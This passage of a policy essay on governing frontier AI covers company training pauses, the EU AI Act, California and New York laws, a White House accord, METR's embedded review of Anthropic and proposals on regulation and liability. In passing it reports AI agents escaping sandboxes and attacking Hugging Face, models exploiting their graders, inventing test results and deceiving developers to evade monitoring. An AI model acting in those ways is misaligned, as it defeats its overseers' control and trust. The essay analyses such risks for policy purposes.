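Of these pauses, only OpenAI's in August was clearly linked to a threshold published in advance, because Astra's hacking ability might have reached the Critical level. But OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack as a separate reason and said it needed an approach beyond its existing framework. The September pause and Anthropic's summer pause were reactions to incidents. The decisions on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra came from the companies' judgements about their own tests, and the November delay came from a standard that Anthropic had only recently adopted.

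Reacting to an incident is better than ignoring it, but developers tend to respond by strengthening containment rather than changing what the model is inclined to do. OpenAI resumed training in October because it had closed its agents' escape routes, though it had less evidence that the agents had become less inclined to look for them. A stronger sandbox is useful whatever a model's objective is, and may be the quickest protection available, but the September escape happened after similar repairs in August.

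The companies' rules may also be too weak to keep up with their progress. In November METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News reports that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before. If a fault takes people as long to understand as it did then, it will be in more capable models by the time they understand it.

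METR's estimate is also close to a condition in Anthropic's policy, under which the company promises delays in some circumstances once AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. The estimate doesn't establish that Anthropic has met the condition, because it covers one kind of task at one company and attributes only part of the speedup to AI. Even then, the promises also depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. Anthropic therefore appears to have gone further in November than its rules clearly required. That speaks well of the decision, but a different chief executive, or the same one under more pressure, could have started pretraining on schedule without breaking the rules.

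## Laws, auditors and evaluators outside the company

Outside checks matter because a company can rewrite its own rules, and it has a reason to weaken them when other people would bear much of the harm from a mistake. Suppose releasing a model six weeks early is worth $1 billion to a company but adds one percentage point to the risk of an accident that does $300 billion in damage. The added expected harm is $3 billion, so the early release is bad for society. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $0.3 billion, and it still expects to profit from the release.

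A law can correct this by making the company pay for more of the harm or by giving someone else the power to stop it. Most current law on advanced AI relies on disclosure instead.

### What current law requires

Among general-purpose models, the European Union's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has systemic risk. A company that offers such a model in the EU must test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that the company restrict or withdraw the model.

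These powers mainly concern models on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes may not count as being on the market. The Commission therefore has no clear power to stop a training run, and its power over internal use is doubtful.

The Act's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess, and includes misalignment with human intent among its causes. Signatories also promise to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. In principle, this could stop a training run, but the company itself judges what is acceptable.

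California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

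SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the law's definition of such an incident leaves out many of the failures that misspecified objectives have caused so far. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only under the deception rule. An agent that invents test results would usually not qualify under either rule.

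New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists Illinois' SB 315 with the other two as a transparency bill that Anthropic supported. Such laws require a company to tell the state about a danger but let the company decide whether to train a model.

The state fines are also small. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, which is large enough to affect a decision about a release.

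### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

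Each company that signed the White House AI accord agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have a committee of independent board members oversee all of this. The companies promised to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

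The accord covers release and also training, when models learn to exploit their graders. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law, appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method. A company could hire a lenient auditor, run weak tests and still claim to have kept its promise. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

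An embedded evaluator sees more than an auditor who reads a finished report. In a September essay quoted by Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. OpenAI then made a matching commitment.

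Access to training makes it much easier for evaluators to find misspecified objectives. An evaluator who sees only the finished model has to guess what its graders rewarded. One working inside the company could check a random sample of training environments for exploits and ask how many warnings reviewers had dismissed, a number that no test of the model would reveal.

According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to employees'. Mowshowitz calls the two companies' commitments excellent but says neither has delivered full employee-like access. He says this is partly because they want to protect their intellectual property, which makes such access expensive and annoying even if they have no misconduct to hide.

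### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 review, a separate project that began before the embedded evaluators arrived, shows what deep access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, including data on unreleased models.

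METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Most of the evidence that Anthropic let it publish comes from the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| How METR measured the acceleration | Result |
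|---|---|
| Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

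METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would have been 1.2 times what it was before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR gave little weight to employees' claims that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR also cautioned that its index might overstate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, a weakness of proxies that affects outside evaluators as much as developers.

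METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

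Anthropic's policy sets one of its thresholds at a factor of two, so the wording mattered. The evidence is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a company that must choose between them has an obvious reason to choose the lower number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

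This is good evidence that outsiders with access can correct a company's account of itself. The public still can't check the correction, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the decision by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

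McCandlish's concern is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but Anthropic could still show the same evidence to a second evaluator or a government agency under a duty of confidentiality. METR's review measured the speed of development, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's graders reward the right behaviour. The embedded team would have to investigate that.

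### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has asked for stronger laws as the evidence of danger has grown. In June he argued that transparency laws were no longer enough, and Anthropic proposed a framework for developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish risk reports at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could block or recall a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

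In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises. The table compares them with existing rules.

| Principle | What the law would require | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks before training a model or using it internally | California's summaries on internal use |
| Testing and auditing | Independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models | The EU's power to restrict or withdraw a model |
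| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders | Voluntary commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps improve future models | Anthropic's own 14-day wait |
| Pacing | Meet safety standards before crossing capability thresholds | Signatories' own judgement under the EU Code |

The last principle would add the power that current law lacks. WPXI quotes Amodei as proposing to slow AI by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. OpenAI's perplexity proposal could supply one such threshold. Blocking training would protect against harm during internal testing, which a rule about releases would come too late to prevent.

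The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, an agency could extend the wait considerably. By the same reasoning as for Anthropic's 14-day wait, a 60-day wait would set the company back by 30 days and a 90-day wait by 45 if the new model would double the speed of research.

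The rule limits how many times a year one generation of models can help build the next, but not how much better each generation can be. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four new generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The law would also have to define "much more capable" carefully. If the wait applied only to models at least 10% better than their predecessors on some index, a company could release a series of models that were each 9% better and never wait.

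Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that goes much further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei rejects a pause for the reasons he gave against a complete halt. His own proposals also face political obstacles. Punto Informatico says a law is more likely under the new Democratic majority in Congress, but that Trump could veto it.

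### Incumbents that write their own rules

Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, thinks that Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage over companies that have to catch up. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes a similar complaint in a post that Freedom Bunker reports. He argues that regulating companies rich enough to employ many lawyers would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out.

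The thresholds in Anthropic's June framework partly address this objection, because a start-up with little revenue and a small research budget would have no new duties. A fast-growing rival would still take on those duties once it became large enough to threaten the leaders. This would hurt competition, but exempting a company with a very capable model because it is new would defeat the purpose of the law.

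Anthropic's lobbying gives more specific grounds for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, says the company has supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that he will make passing his principles a top priority. As a fair test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

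Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can remain independent. The government requires banks to accept supervisors and can punish banks that resist them, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could withdraw their access. He adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn much less than the employees they work beside, many will eventually apply to join them, and if Anthropic matches those salaries, it will be paying the people who evaluate it. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

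METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest because it runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It has also published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic, including its May criticism of an earlier risk report. Karpf's criticism therefore applies more to METR's lack of power than to its honesty so far. A law could give evaluators a right of access that the company can't revoke, pay them from a levy on the whole industry, and make them wait before joining a company they have inspected.

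### Reports without consequences

Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't see how to write a rule that a company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, so the legal document may differ from the one the company takes seriously. OpenAI also keeps two documents, and describes the older one as including internal practices that go beyond the law. A stricter internal policy is better than none, but the public can enforce only the legal document.

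He has the same worry about tests and audits. Large developers already test their models before release and often invite outsiders to do so, but they don't have to act on a bad result. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that Amodei's proposals could create "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval. They doubt that regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become.

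A rule that requires a test should also specify what happens if the company fails it. For example, an auditor might examine 300 randomly chosen training environments and require the company to stop using the whole set if more than three reward a hack. This would be easier to enforce than a duty to keep misalignment "low". The company could still make the sample look clean, so the auditor would have to choose the environments without warning and keep changing the method of inspection. No such rule would fully answer Westover and Sheffield, because a model can be dangerous even if its environments pass.

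### When the regulator is wrong

Le Pogam calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. An official might block a safe model out of excessive caution, or to help a favoured company. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, ten of them dangerous. If it blocks eight of the dangerous models and a tenth of the safe ones, nine of the 17 models it blocks will be safe.

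A regulator that blocks eight dangerous models and nine safe ones could still do more good than harm. If each mistaken block causes a six-week delay, the nine together lose about one year of a model's benefits. If each dangerous model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster as bad as losing 100 years of those benefits, blocking all eight would save 40 years of benefits on average. If the disaster were only as bad as losing one year of benefits, blocking them would save 0.4 years, and the regulator would do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they support giving regulators the power to block models that pose the gravest dangers and using a lighter approach for ordinary faults. Short initial blocks, published reasons and a quick appeal to a court would also limit the damage a bad official could do.

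An American law doesn't bind Chinese companies. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The policies Amodei supports include three bills on advanced chips. If the lead is 6 to 12 months, one 45-day setback would leave most of it intact, but several in a year could use up much of it. A law could therefore let the agency shorten the wait if a foreign rival came close, though companies would then have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

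### Whether liability would do better

Liability has an advantage over regulation because nobody has to predict which models are dangerous. A court makes the company pay after harm occurs. In the example at the start of this section, a company that believed it would have to pay for all $300 billion of damage if it occurred would face an expected bill of $3 billion and give up the early release. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to enforce existing rules and hold the industry liable.

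The incentive weakens quickly if the company might not have to pay for the damage. If victims could prove who caused the accident only one time in five, the expected bill would fall to $0.6 billion and the release would be profitable again. A company worth $50 billion couldn't pay more than that, so its expected bill would be at most $0.5 billion. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount available to victims, though not enough to cover the largest disasters.

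Amodei wants companies to be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and he doesn't want compliance with AI regulation to protect them from lawsuits. Under this standard, a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing even if its model did great damage. The company would have a reason to repair known faults in its graders, but less reason to ask whether it should train the model at all. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability should supplement regulation, not replace it.

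Liability works best for harms like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim is identifiable and investigators can trace the agents to a company. In such cases it may be more effective than California's fines, because damages can grow with the harm. But liability could make companies less candid, since a frank risk report might help a victim prove that the company knew about the danger. Mandatory reports would reduce this problem, especially if embedded evaluators could compare them with the company's internal records.
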